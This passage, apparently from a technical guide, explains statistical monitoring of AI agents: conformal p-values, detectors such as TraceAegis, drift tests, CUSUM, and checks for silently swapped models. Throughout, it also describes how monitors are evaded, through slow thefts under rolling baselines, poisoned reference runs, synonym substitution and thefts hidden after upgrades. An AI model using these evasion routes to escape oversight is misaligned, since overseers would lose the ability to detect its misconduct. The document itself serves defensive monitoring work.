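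A surprise of 9 and a distance of four standard deviations aren't directly comparable, and neither gives a false-alarm rate unless the team assumes a bell curve or something similar. A conformal p-value solves both problems by ranking the new run against reference runs. The team uses one part of its normal runs to estimate the means and probabilities, then scores the other part. It needs separate runs for scoring because a detector tends to give lower scores to the runs it was fitted to. With n scored reference runs, the p-value is:

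p = (1 + number of reference runs that score at least as high as the new run) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 300 reference runs score at least as high as the new run, p = 3/301, or just under 1%. If the team alarms whenever p is 1% or less, at most 1% of harmless runs will cause an alarm on average, whatever the shape of the score distribution. This limit holds only if the new runs come from the same conditions as the reference runs, so a mismatch between replay and live work can invalidate it.

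The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a team that wants to alarm at 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 reference runs:

| Reference runs | Days to collect at 36 a day | Highest plausible rate of a behavior never seen | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 1% |
| 300 | 8 | 1% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 278 | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Even 9,999 runs are barely enough. According to *Beyond Validity* (2026), whether a reference is large enough depends on the number of runs expected in the relevant tail, and here that is only one. The alarm limit is the highest score in the reference, so a different 9,999 runs could have given a very different limit.

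The guarantee holds on average over all the references that a team might have collected. With 9,999 runs in the reference and an alarm set at 1 in 10,000, about one team in 20 will get a limit that flags more than 3 in 10,000 harmless runs. With 99,999 runs, about one team in 20 will get a limit that flags more than about 1.6 in 10,000. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) simulated a related guarantee, on the share of false discoveries, and found that it held for a single reference without a correction only when the reference was very large.

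Attacks mistakenly included in the reference usually make the monitor less sensitive. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that such outliers tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of later outliers. If three of 300 reference runs were thefts that scored at least as high as a new theft, the new theft's p-value can't be lower than 4/301, or about 1.3%, and an alarm set at 1% will miss it.

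### Features that hardly vary

A distance in standard deviations isn't informative when the standard deviation is close to zero. Suppose the refund agent made five tool calls in 299 of 300 runs and six in the other. The mean is 5.003 and the standard deviation is 0.058, so the run with six calls is 17 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, a run that far from the mean would essentially never happen, but here it happened once in 300 runs. If all 300 runs had made five calls, the standard deviation would be zero and the software couldn't compute a distance.

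**Adding between-version variance.** A team can widen the limit by the amount the agent's mean usually moves when somebody changes the prompt or model. The calculation adds variances, as with the variances within and between tasks. In the clerk-and-agent example, the agent's standard deviation is 2 within a version. If the means of different versions have a standard deviation of 5, the limit becomes:

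40 + 3 × √(2² + 5²) = 56.2 records

This is well above the old limit of 46. When the prompt edit moves the mean to 48, the new limit is still about four standard deviations above it, so false alarms are very rare. A day of 60 records still causes an alarm. But the monitor becomes almost blind to smaller thefts:

| Extra records a thief takes per day | Days with an alarm, limit of 46 | Days with an alarm, limit of 56.2 |
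|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | Almost none |
| 10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 15 | Almost all | 28% |
| 20 | Almost all | 97% |

A thief who takes ten records a day could copy 300 in a month with about a 3% chance of triggering an alarm. To catch such a thief, a team has to combine evidence from many runs.

The between-version figure is also hard to estimate. If the 5 comes from only five past versions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14. Replaying the same tasks through old versions improves the estimate, as long as the provider still offers the old models. When the security team knows about an edit, rerunning the reference is better than permanently widening the limit. The wide limit can then cover the hours or days until the new reference is ready, and any changes nobody reported.

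**Pooling across similar agents.** A new agent may look very steady just because it has made few runs. The team can average its variance with that of similar agents, weighted by the number of runs. Suppose a new agent has a variance of 0.04 over ten runs, while similar agents typically have a variance of 4, which the team decides to count as another ten runs. The combined variance is (10 × 0.04 + 10 × 4)/20 = 2.02, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 0.2. If the agent's own variance stayed at 0.04, the combined standard deviation would fall to about 0.3 after 1,000 runs. Until then, the monitor will be too lenient if the agent is in fact steadier than its peers.

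Cho and colleagues offer some support for pooling runs from different models. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, they built one map of transitions from the runs of four models, and every model's runs fitted it perfectly. They infer that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's routes more than the model does. This is limited evidence, because any run used to build the map will fit it unless it contains a rare transition that the researchers filtered out. A stronger test would be to build the map from three models' runs and check whether the fourth model's runs fit it. The fit also shows only which steps can follow which, not how often they do. A team might reasonably pool its lists of normal transitions across models while keeping token counts separate for each model.

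A team can score a run using empirical quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the reference runs fall. Conformal p-values use the same idea, and neither method needs a standard deviation. If all 300 reference runs made five calls, a run with six gets a p-value of 1/301, which marks the run as rare but not impossible. A run with 200 calls gets the same p-value, so the team can also record how far each run departs from the reference for the analyst.

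For choices such as which tool to call or what kind of recipient to email, Cho and colleagues' formula adds 1 to each option's count so that an unseen option doesn't have a probability of zero. This smoothing works badly when there are many options. ATBench, one of the benchmarks in Zavrak's study, has 2,084 tools. If all of them were possible next steps, the refund that followed 450 of 500 opened orders would have an estimated probability of 451/2,584, or 17%, instead of 90%. Adding a much smaller number than 1, or including only the tools in the agent's configuration as options, mostly fixes this.

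These methods suit different features:

| Remedy | Most useful for | Sensitivity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Between-version variance | Counts that move with prompt and model updates | Thefts small enough to fit under the wider limit |
| Pooling | New agents with few runs | Small changes in an agent steadier than its peers |
| Empirical quantiles | Any numerical feature with plenty of reference runs | The difference between unusual and extreme |
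| Smoothed counts | Tools, recipients and other choices | New choices, if there are many options and few runs |

Some constant features are better handled by a fixed rule. If the refund agent has only ever emailed the customer on the ticket, a rule can forbid emailing anyone else, and there is little reason to estimate how improbable another recipient is. A smoothed count is enough for policy lookups, because an extra lookup is harmless.

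Praetor, the firewall in Dang's *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (2026), learns which tool calls may follow which and a range for each numeric argument, with 5% of slack. If past refunds went up to $100, it allows refunds up to $105. For text, it allows values close in meaning to past ones, but attackers who substituted synonyms got past this check 18% of the time. Dang concludes that even a system built around learned behavior needs fixed rules for sensitive arguments, in the form of exact lists of permitted values.

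### TraceAegis, step by step

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns the order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions under which it makes them. One of the test agents directs patients to clinic departments. It gets a list of valid symptom keywords from one tool and recommended departments from a second, then fetches a checklist from each department's own tool.

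TraceAegis first assigns each tool a level based on its position in normal runs. The keyword tool is at level 1, the recommendation tool at level 2 and the department tools at level 3. It then splits each run into units that contain one tool from each level. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort produces two units:

- Get keywords, recommend departments, orthopedics
- Get keywords, recommend departments, psychiatry

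The agent can contact the two departments in either order and still produce the same units, so the reference has to cover much less. With 18 departments there are 306 possible ordered pairs, and a table like that of Forrest and colleagues would have to include every normal pair. The reference for TraceAegis needs only 18 units. If a new run contains a unit that isn't in the reference, the software flags it.

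Runs that pass this check get a second check, on their content. While building the reference, a language model reads each unit and writes a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics". It then merges rules that have the same sequence of calls, so the merged rule for orthopedics might cover knee pain or arm pain. For a new run, the model checks whether the symptoms fit the department. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat fails, even though the order of its calls is familiar.

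Two design choices make the reference more permissive than it may seem. New runs can add relationships between tools but never remove any, so a single attack among those runs can make a bad route permanently acceptable. The content check accepts a condition if at least one item matches and tells the model to tolerate extra items, so an attacker might get a malicious item through by adding it to a legitimate one.

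Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and a second agent that files purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviors for each agent. Half of the abnormal behaviors had an unfamiliar, malicious sequence, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. Recall is the share of abnormal behaviors caught, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

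| | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.967 | 0.930 |
| Recall | 0.963 | 0.933 |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| Unfamiliar sequences caught | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Familiar sequences with wrong content caught | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

These are the F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.93 that the paper's introduction reports, although the introduction assigns them to the opposite agents.

Precision, recall and accuracy together show how often the monitor flags normal runs, which F1 doesn't show directly. In the clinic test, a recall of 0.963 means that TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs. With a precision of 0.967, it must have raised about 299 alarms, ten of them false. The paper's accuracy figure implies that the test included 300 normal runs, so the false-alarm rate was about 3.3%. The same calculation for purchasing gives 21 false alarms, or 7%. At these rates, an agent making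 36 runs a day would cause one to three false alarms a day.

TraceAegis's performance depends heavily on the language model it uses. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, its F1 fell to 0.81 for the clinic and 0.74 for purchasing, and it flagged about 36% of the clinic's normal runs. Splitting runs into units mattered more than the content rules. With DeepSeek-V3, removing the units lowered the clinic's F1 from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the content rules lowered it only to 0.908.

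In a red-team exercise, Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The attacks made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, or run a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 anomalies (94%). This is encouraging because the agent was a production system, but Liu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for it. The agent also followed five stages in a nearly fixed order, which makes a change in order easy to spot.

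### Detectors since TraceAegis

Several detectors from 2026 also learn from past runs. Their tests differ too much for a ranking, but the share of harmless work they disrupt gives an idea of what is achievable:

| Detector | Harmless runs flagged or blocked | Attacks or anomalies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis (Liu and colleagues) | 3.3% and 7% | 96% and 93% |
| Skynet (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.89% | 83% to 100%, depending on the benchmark |
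| Praetor (Dang) | 2.0% of tasks fail | All but 2.2% in structured workflows |
| Agent-Sentry (Sequeira and Iqbal) | 4.9% | 94.3% |

Skynet has the lowest false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 4,494 normal runs and set the alarm threshold at a high quantile of those runs' scores. On 562 new normal runs, it raised about five false alarms. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

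Zhang and colleagues also retested TraceAegis. Its false-alarm rate was 3.4%, close to the clinic figure. It caught 96% and 95% of anomalies on two benchmarks but only 35% on ATBench, whose attacks are more varied. The comparison may be unfair to TraceAegis because every detector received the same graphs, which may have lacked the text its content rules need. The normal runs also came from different datasets than the anomalies, so any detector could have scored well partly by recognizing an unfamiliar dataset.

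Praetor and Agent-Sentry act before a tool call runs, so their false alarms interrupt legitimate work instead of adding to an analyst's queue. Praetor discards any combination of a tool and its preceding calls that it saw fewer than three times. This keeps a single attack in the reference from being treated as normal, but it also blocks very rare legitimate routes. Dang recommends Praetor for agents with one narrow role and expects more failed tasks from agents with open-ended work. Agent-Sentry sends only unclear cases to a language model, which compares the proposed action with the user's request.

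*TrajAD* (2026) instead trains a language model on both normal and anomalous runs. The model can learn to locate the step where a run went wrong, but a company first needs anomalous runs to train it on.

The evidence so far is discouraging for companies that hope to use a ready-made detector instead of collecting their own reference. Abbasi and colleagues trained five simple detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another. All five did about as well as guessing, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one of them reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request did much better, with an AUC of 0.93. This method used no reference runs, but it flagged 17% of harmless runs when the judge was an open-weight model.

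New tools make detectors less accurate even within a single benchmark. When Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector on a type of work whose tools it had never seen, its false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. Resetting the alarm limit with 200 local runs brought the rate down to 22–31%, but the same fix left another detector catching only 12–27% of attacks. A company that gives its agent new tools should expect to collect new reference runs and refit the detector, since moving the alarm limit alone won't restore its ability to tell good runs from bad.

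## Detecting a change across many runs

All of these detectors score one run at a time, so they miss changes that don't make any single run look odd. Suppose the refund agent used to check the refund policy after opening an order in 10% of runs, and now does so in 20%. The cause might be a prompt edit, or an instruction planted to make the agent look for loopholes. Every run still follows one of the agent's two normal routes, and only the proportions have changed. A monitor can detect this kind of change, called a distribution shift, only by comparing many recent runs with many earlier ones.

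### Comparing two batches of runs

A chi-square test compares counts, such as how often the agent took each route:

| | Reference runs | Recent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refund straight away | 450 | 160 |
| Policy check first | 50 | 40 |

If nothing had changed, both batches would have the same rate of policy checks. The best estimate of that rate is 90 out of 700, or 12.9%, so the team would expect 25.7 checks in the 200 recent runs instead of 40. The test makes this comparison for all four cells and adds up the results:

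χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The total here is 12.8. When there is no real change, a table of this size gives a total above 3.84 in 5% of comparisons and above 12.8 in fewer than one in 2,000.

The test ignores the arguments of calls and the order in which they occur. It also assumes that the counts are independent, so the table counts runs rather than calls. If one run gets stuck and checks the policy 40 times, a table of calls would show a large shift even though the other 199 runs were normal.

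The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two batches of runs on one numeric feature, such as tokens per run. For every value, it computes the share of runs in each batch at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the shares. Suppose 80% of 300 reference runs used at most 10,000 tokens, but only 60% of 100 recent runs did. The largest gap is then at least 0.20. With batches of this size, a gap above 0.16 occurs by chance in about 5% of comparisons.

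This test doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve, but it can miss large changes in a small share of runs. If 2% of runs start using thirty times as many tokens, they widen the gap it measures by at most 0.02. It also looks at only one feature. A test on the approval rate would miss the change described in *Recursive Governance* (2026), where an agent still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit.

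Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole traces. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two traces are. For n reference traces x and m recent traces y, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

MMD² = Σ k(x_i, x_j) / n(n − 1) + Σ k(y_i, y_j) / m(m − 1) − 2 Σ k(x_i, y_j) / nm

The first two sums leave out each trace's comparison with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average similarity within the recent batch, minus twice the average similarity between the batches. If the agent hasn't changed, traces from different batches resemble each other about as much as traces within each batch do, so MMD² is close to zero.

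The simplest kernel is 1 if two runs took the same route and 0 if they didn't. Two random reference runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two recent runs with probability 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.74. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, which equals the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies, (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.2)². *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this kind to compare agents' tool choices.

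Other kernels use more of the trace. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared texts with a kernel based on the number of positions at which they share the same token. The equivalent for traces would count the steps at which both runs made the same call. One extra lookup near the start would then misalign every later step, as it did in Yagubyan's measure of argument consistency.

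To judge whether an MMD is large, the team pools the runs, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new batches and recomputes the MMD, thousands of times in all. The p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the original. With a suitable kernel, MMD can find changes in combinations of features that the other two tests miss. But it produces a single number, so an analyst still has to find out what changed.

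### Repeating a test

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant to be run once. If a team runs it every hour on a fresh batch, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If the batches overlap, that chance grows more slowly, but it still grows.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms about language-model judges, which score another system's answers. A common way to check a judge is to compare its scores with human scores over a rolling window, repeating an ordinary 5% significance test whenever a new score arrives. On streams where nothing changed, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another.

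Sequential tests allow a team to check the data as often as it likes. One kind, the e-process, works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with $1 and chooses each stake before seeing the next observation. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair or worse, so the bettor doesn't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the general rule of raising the alarm when the money reaches 1/α dollars, which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α.

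Li's e-process raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. It detected 97% of changed judges on the first dataset and 83% to 100% on the second, depending on the change. A more traditional sequential test also kept false alarms low, but it detected a subtle change to the judge only 8% of the time on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

### Continuous watching with CUSUM

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule:

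new total = max(0, old total + log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of the new observation x under the baseline, and f₁(x) is its probability after the change the team wants to detect. If the baseline is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the change raises the mean by δ, the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) simplifies to (δ/σ²) × (x − μ − δ/2).

Return to the agent that reads an average of 40 records a day with a standard deviation of 2, and suppose a thief starts taking four more. The formula becomes (4/4) × (x − 40 − 2), or x − 42. Each day, the software adds the number of records, subtracts 42, and resets the total to zero if it is negative:

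| Day | Records | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0 |
| 2 | 43 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 (theft begins) | 44 | 2 |
| 5 | 45 | 5 |
| 6 | 43 | 6 |
| 7 | 44 | 8 |
| 8 | 45 | 11 |

With a limit of 9.21, the alarm sounds on day 8, the fifth day of the theft. No single day exceeds the old daily limit of 46.

The limit of 9.21 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a CUSUM with a limit of h runs for at least e^h observations on average before a false alarm. With this limit, the average is at least 10,000 observations, or more than 27 years of daily counts.

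The time to detection is roughly the limit divided by the average daily gain after the change. For bell curves, that gain is δ²/(2σ²), which is 16/8 = 2 for the agent and 16/450 = 0.036 for the clerk, whose standard deviation is 15. The last row below shows how long a limit on single days would take if it caused one false alarm in 10,000 days:

| | Agent | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 15 |
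| Average daily gain after the rise | 2 | 0.036 |
| Days until CUSUM detects the rise | About 5 | About 259 |
| Records stolen by then | 20 | 1,036 |
| Days until a single-day limit detects it | About 23 | About 3,600 |

The clerk's standard deviation is 7.5 times the agent's, so the detection delay is 7.5², or about 56, times as long. This is the best argument for measuring an agent's own spread instead of using the spread measured for employees.

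### How real traces break the assumptions

These delays apply when the team knows the size of the shift, daily counts follow a bell curve with a known spread, and each day's count is independent of the others.

A CUSUM can miss a shift much smaller than the one it was designed for. If the thief takes only one extra record a day, its total falls by one record a day on average and keeps returning to zero. The team could design the CUSUM for a rise of two records, which would take about 18 days to detect, or run several CUSUMs side by side. The team also needs a separate CUSUM to detect falls.

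An error in the estimated spread does more damage. If the agent's true standard deviation is 3 but the team estimated 2, false alarms come about every ten months on average instead of decades apart. Dependence between days also makes false alarms more frequent, because a busy week raises the total day after day. A single harmless day of 60 records can trigger the alarm too, because it adds 18 to the total. A team that wants to detect only lasting changes can cap how much one day adds.

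Detection delays in practice can also be much longer than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect the point in a text where a language model starts to make things up. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the trained detector took 11 to 13 tokens on average, counting only the cases it caught.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, ran CUSUM over the steps within each run and, instead of relying on the formula, set the limit at the 95th percentile of the highest totals that healthy runs reached. A security team can do the same with long stretches of normal daily counts. However, CUSUM needs time to build up evidence. When at least nine steps remained after a failure began, the detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a detector without memory.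 With three steps or fewer remaining, it was 9 points higher.

### Checking whether an interface still serves the same model

Providers sometimes change the model behind an interface without telling customers. The company's own change log won't show this, but the company can check for it by sending the interface the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed MMD for this purpose, but it often misses small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider swapped in quantized versions of small models, the test detected the swap less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would report a swap about that often even if nothing had changed. The MMD between two copies of the same model could also be quite large, even at a reputable provider.

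Token probabilities reveal much more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and compared the average log probabilities of the first token of the reply. They tested the method on 290 slightly altered models:

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
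| MMD on text | 0.67 | $146 |

Hourly checks of 189 commercial endpoints (each one provider's interface to one model) over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. The providers that replied wouldn't give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The checks also can't distinguish a new model from new server software.

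A follow-up needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If an update raises one token's score by 0.1, that token's chance rises to 99.995%. If the scores had been 10 apart, the same update would have had no visible effect.

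Using up to five such prompts, each sampled three times a day, they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public changelog entry about the provider Together AI redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

An agent's steadiest features cause almost no false alarms in a monitor, but they may stay the same even when the underlying model changes. A company that wants to detect small model updates should therefore also monitor some tasks on which the agent is nearly undecided.

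Both methods are hard to use with the newest commercial models, because many restrict temperature settings and token probabilities. Other recent tests suit open-weight models, which a company can run itself for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply from the API among several from a trusted copy, and outperformed both MMD and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the same number of queries. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each reply by how likely the claimed model is to produce it. Both tests use ordinary prompts, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize an audit and route it to the claimed model. For a closed model, the practical choice is to repeat a set of prompts and compare the agent's tool choices, as *AgentProv* does.

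### Studies of drift in agents

There is less evidence on how agents drift in use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into a stability index from 0 to 1, including a chi-square statistic for tool frequencies and the edit distance between tool sequences. The index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions and triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems succeeded at 51% of tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones. These numbers come from a simulation, so they follow from Rath's assumptions and don't measure how often real agents drift. The index can also miss a large change in tool use, because the three measures of tool use make up only 25% of it. If all three fell to zero while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which would not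 trigger the alarm.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* presents Governor, a system that uses chi-square tests to adjust its own rules on a working agent. One of its seven rules is that the agent should change direction after many exploratory steps in a row. After every 50 traces, Governor compares the success rates of runs with and without each rule's intervention, and tightens or loosens the rule. It does this only if both groups have at least 20 runs. The limit on exploratory steps rose from 8 to 12 because the lower limit made almost no difference to success. Another rule, against long runs, was disabled after tasks of more than 15 steps were found to succeed 97.4% of the time.

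Governor's tests have the repeated-testing problem. The 246 runs after its launch allowed four rounds of up to seven tests. If no rule had any effect and the tests were independent, 28 tests at the 5% level would have a 76% chance of producing at least one spurious adjustment. The groups also aren't comparable, since runs in which a rule intervened averaged 16.3 steps and the other runs averaged 5.6.

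The agent's success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3% after the launch. Nobody edited the prompt during the eight days of data collection, so prompt changes don't explain the rise, but there was no randomized control group to rule out easier tasks. The drop in average run length from 22.2 steps to 14.0 may be more useful to a security team, because a system that corrects an agent while it works also changes the agent's baseline.

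### Finding the cause of a shift

A shift alarm doesn't show what caused the shift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves and its tools among the things that can drift. A team can narrow down the cause by checking the change log, repeating a fixed set of test tasks every day, and running a copy of the old configuration in parallel on today's requests. The copy must not be able to issue refunds or send emails.

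| Cause | Change log | Fixed test tasks | Old configuration in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company switches models | Entry | Shift | Differs from the new one |
| Provider changes the model silently | No entry | Shift | Shifts too |
| Authorized prompt edit | Entry, if the editor made one | Shift | Differs from the new one |
| Attacker edits the prompt | No entry | Shift | Differs from the new one |
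| Changed tool | Entry, if the company runs the tool | Shift, if the tasks use the live tool | Shifts too |
| Different requests | No entry | No shift | Shifts too |
| Malicious instruction in a document | No entry | No shift, unless a task reads the document | Shifts too, if it also obeys |

A silent model change looks the same as a change in an outside supplier's tool. To tell them apart, the team can repeat the test tasks with recorded tool results. If the shift remains, the tool isn't the cause. A legitimate prompt edit that nobody logged also looks the same as an attacker's edit.

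The two causes that are hardest to tell apart are a change in customers' requests and a malicious instruction in a document. The team can first compare runs within each type of task. If the agent handles more disputed payments than before but treats each one the same way, the mix of requests explains the shift. If behavior has changed within a type, an analyst should check whether the affected runs read the same document.

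Running both configurations on the same tickets also saves time. In the refund example, the agent's own variation had a standard deviation of 1 record, and differences between customers had a standard deviation of 2. To detect an increase of half a record per run at three standard errors, the team needs about 360 tickets for each configuration if the tickets differ. If both configurations handle the same tickets, the differences between customers cancel out and the team needs only 72.

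An agent with memory can change even if its configuration doesn't. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses paired runs to measure how much of a change comes from memory. It compares the next actions in each pair by tool, arguments and order of calls, then looks at the effect on security and on the rest of the task.

Li's experiments are a good test of the fixed-task method. Li repeatedly gave the judge the same 200 answers, which people had already scored, while it also scored new answers from the product. A decline in the product couldn't affect those 200 answers, so any shift in their scores meant the judge had changed. When Li made the judge stricter, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other.

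The method worked only with frequent checks. In another experiment, Li used 50 fixed answers and rescored one after every 20 new items instead of every five. The main monitor then usually raised its alarm first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A security team should likewise run its fixed tasks often enough to reveal a change about as soon as live traffic does, or wait for more test results before naming a cause.

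### When to rebuild the baseline

A team should rebuild the baseline after confirming a configuration change, because the old baseline can become useless. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and used it on another that did the same tasks with the same tools. The monitor distinguished failed runs from healthy ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53, and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model's runs raised the AUC to 0.89.

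An alarm alone isn't a good reason to rebuild the baseline, since the new one might include an attack. Many systems avoid the decision by updating constantly, for example by comparing each day with the previous 30. Suppose a thief using the agent with 40 records a day takes, on average, 0.1 extra records on the first day, 0.2 on the second and so on. The 30-day mean rises too and stays only about 1.6 records behind. That is below the two-record margin that the CUSUM subtracts each day, so its total doesn't build up. After 100 days the thief is taking ten records a day, and the monitor still treats this as normal. A CUSUM with its baseline fixed at 40 would typically raise an alarm by about day 34, when the thief had taken some 60 records.

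In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found the same trade-off in a simulation. Five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. A fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned the new answers. A baseline that covered the last 200 steps avoided this.

Next, Helm and colleagues made one agent give a planted reply more and more often, until it did so 75% of the time. When the increase took ten steps, the rolling baseline clearly detected it. When it took 800 steps, the group's behavior stayed mostly within the limits, while the other agents' accuracy declined and didn't recover. They also proved that once a sudden, lasting shift fills the whole window, the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the shift. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same flaw.

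Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker. That may well be true of a monitor that uses only behavioral data, but a company can also check its change log. If an agent has no memory and its tasks are stable, legitimate shifts in its behavior should mostly coincide with logged changes, so the team can keep the baseline fixed between those changes. Agents that learn from their surroundings are harder to monitor and may need both a rolling baseline and a fixed one.

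Even if the team rebuilds the baseline only after logged changes, an attacker can wait for a model upgrade and hide a theft in the new reference runs. To limit this risk, the team can build the first version of the new baseline from test tasks in an isolated environment and compare live runs with it before adding them. It should also keep the original baseline and check how far each new one has moved from it. Five upgrades that each add two records to the daily mean may look harmless one at a time, but together they add ten, as much as the thief took after 100 days.

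## Choosing the alarm threshold

Whether a team measures anomalies by distance in standard deviations, p-value or CUSUM total, it has to choose the value that triggers an alarm. A more sensitive threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. The choice is difficult mainly because harmful runs are rare.

### The base-rate calculation

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked out the consequences for software that looks for intruders. The same argument applies to agents. Suppose ten of a million runs are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 9/1,009, or 0.9%. In general:

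precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. Catching all ten harmful runs would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while halving f would nearly double it. The monitor could raise only nine false alarms if half of all alarms were to be real, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 111,000.

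Axelsson derived a similar requirement for a small computer network with two intrusions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. The anomaly detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

Even a precision of 50% may be too low for people to keep paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device that was wrong half the time. Attackers can take advantage of this distrust. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should attack an alarm system during working hours, because guards are used to false alarms then.

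The number of alarms and their precision are separate problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 36 runs a day causes about 13 false alarms a year, which any team can review. A fleet of 1,000 such agents causes 36 a day. Precision is 0.9% in both cases, so even the team with 13 false alarms a year will probably stop expecting any alarm to be real.

### Whether steady agents can meet the target

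On a bell curve, one value in 111,000 lies more than 4.29 standard deviations above the mean. The table applies this to the clerk and the agent who each read an average of 40 records a day, with each day counted as one case:

| | Agent | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 15 |
| Limit that one harmless day in 111,000 exceeds | 48.6 | 104.3 |
| Extra records a thief must take for a 90% chance of an alarm | 11 | 84 |

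The team sets both limits in standard deviations, so low variance lets it catch a much smaller theft with the same number of false alarms.

The limit of 48.6 relies on the bell curve holding far out in the tail, where a team has almost no data. Chebyshev's inequality doesn't need that assumption, but it guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 111,000 only at 333 standard deviations, or 706 records. The right limit for a real agent is somewhere between 48.6 and 706. To confirm that a limit achieves this rate, a team would need about 333,000 independent harmless days without an alarm. A conformal p-value that low requires at least 111,000 reference days.

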